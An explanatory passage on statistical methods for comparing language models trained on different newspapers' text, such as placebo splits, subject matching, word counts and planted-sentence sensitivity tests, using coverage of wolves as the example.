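Repeating the training with new seeds shows how much a score varies when the text stays the same. Two samples from one newspaper also differ by chance, because a striking article about wolves may end up in one and not the other. A placebo split measures both kinds of variation. The researcher randomly divides one newspaper's articles into two halves, trains a model on each, and calculates the difference in the score. Since the halves come from the same source, any difference is noise.

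If ten placebo splits give differences between −0.5 and 0.6, a difference of 0.4 between two newspapers is unremarkable, but one of 1.5 would need an explanation. Each article should go entirely into one half, since its sentences share a subject and an author. On a forum, the same should apply to all of a user's posts. The real comparison should use samples the same size as the halves and the same number of training steps, because smaller samples are noisier.

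A placebo split can't show why two newspapers differ. If one is published in sheep-farming country, its model may link wolves with danger because the paper reports attacks on sheep. The difference in the text would be real, but it might reflect local events more than the paper's attitude. Matching articles by subject before training would reduce this problem, as it does when one model fills the blanks in both texts.

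Researchers could also count words directly, for example how often each newspaper calls wolves dangerous or how many tweets per quarter mention forgetting a mask, and read a sample of the sentences. If a phrase occurs hundreds of times in each corpus, the counts may answer the question without a model. Wald and Pfahler argue for using a model because it can pick up associations from beyond the sentences that mention a group. This is most useful when direct mentions are rare, but counts are then least able to confirm the result.

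A researcher can test whether the method detects a difference by planting one. They could split one body of text at random into two halves, add to one half 50 sentences that describe wolves as dangerous, train a model on each half, and compare the models' scores. If the planted difference doesn't stand out from the noise, then finding no difference between two real newspapers is little evidence that they write about wolves in the same way.
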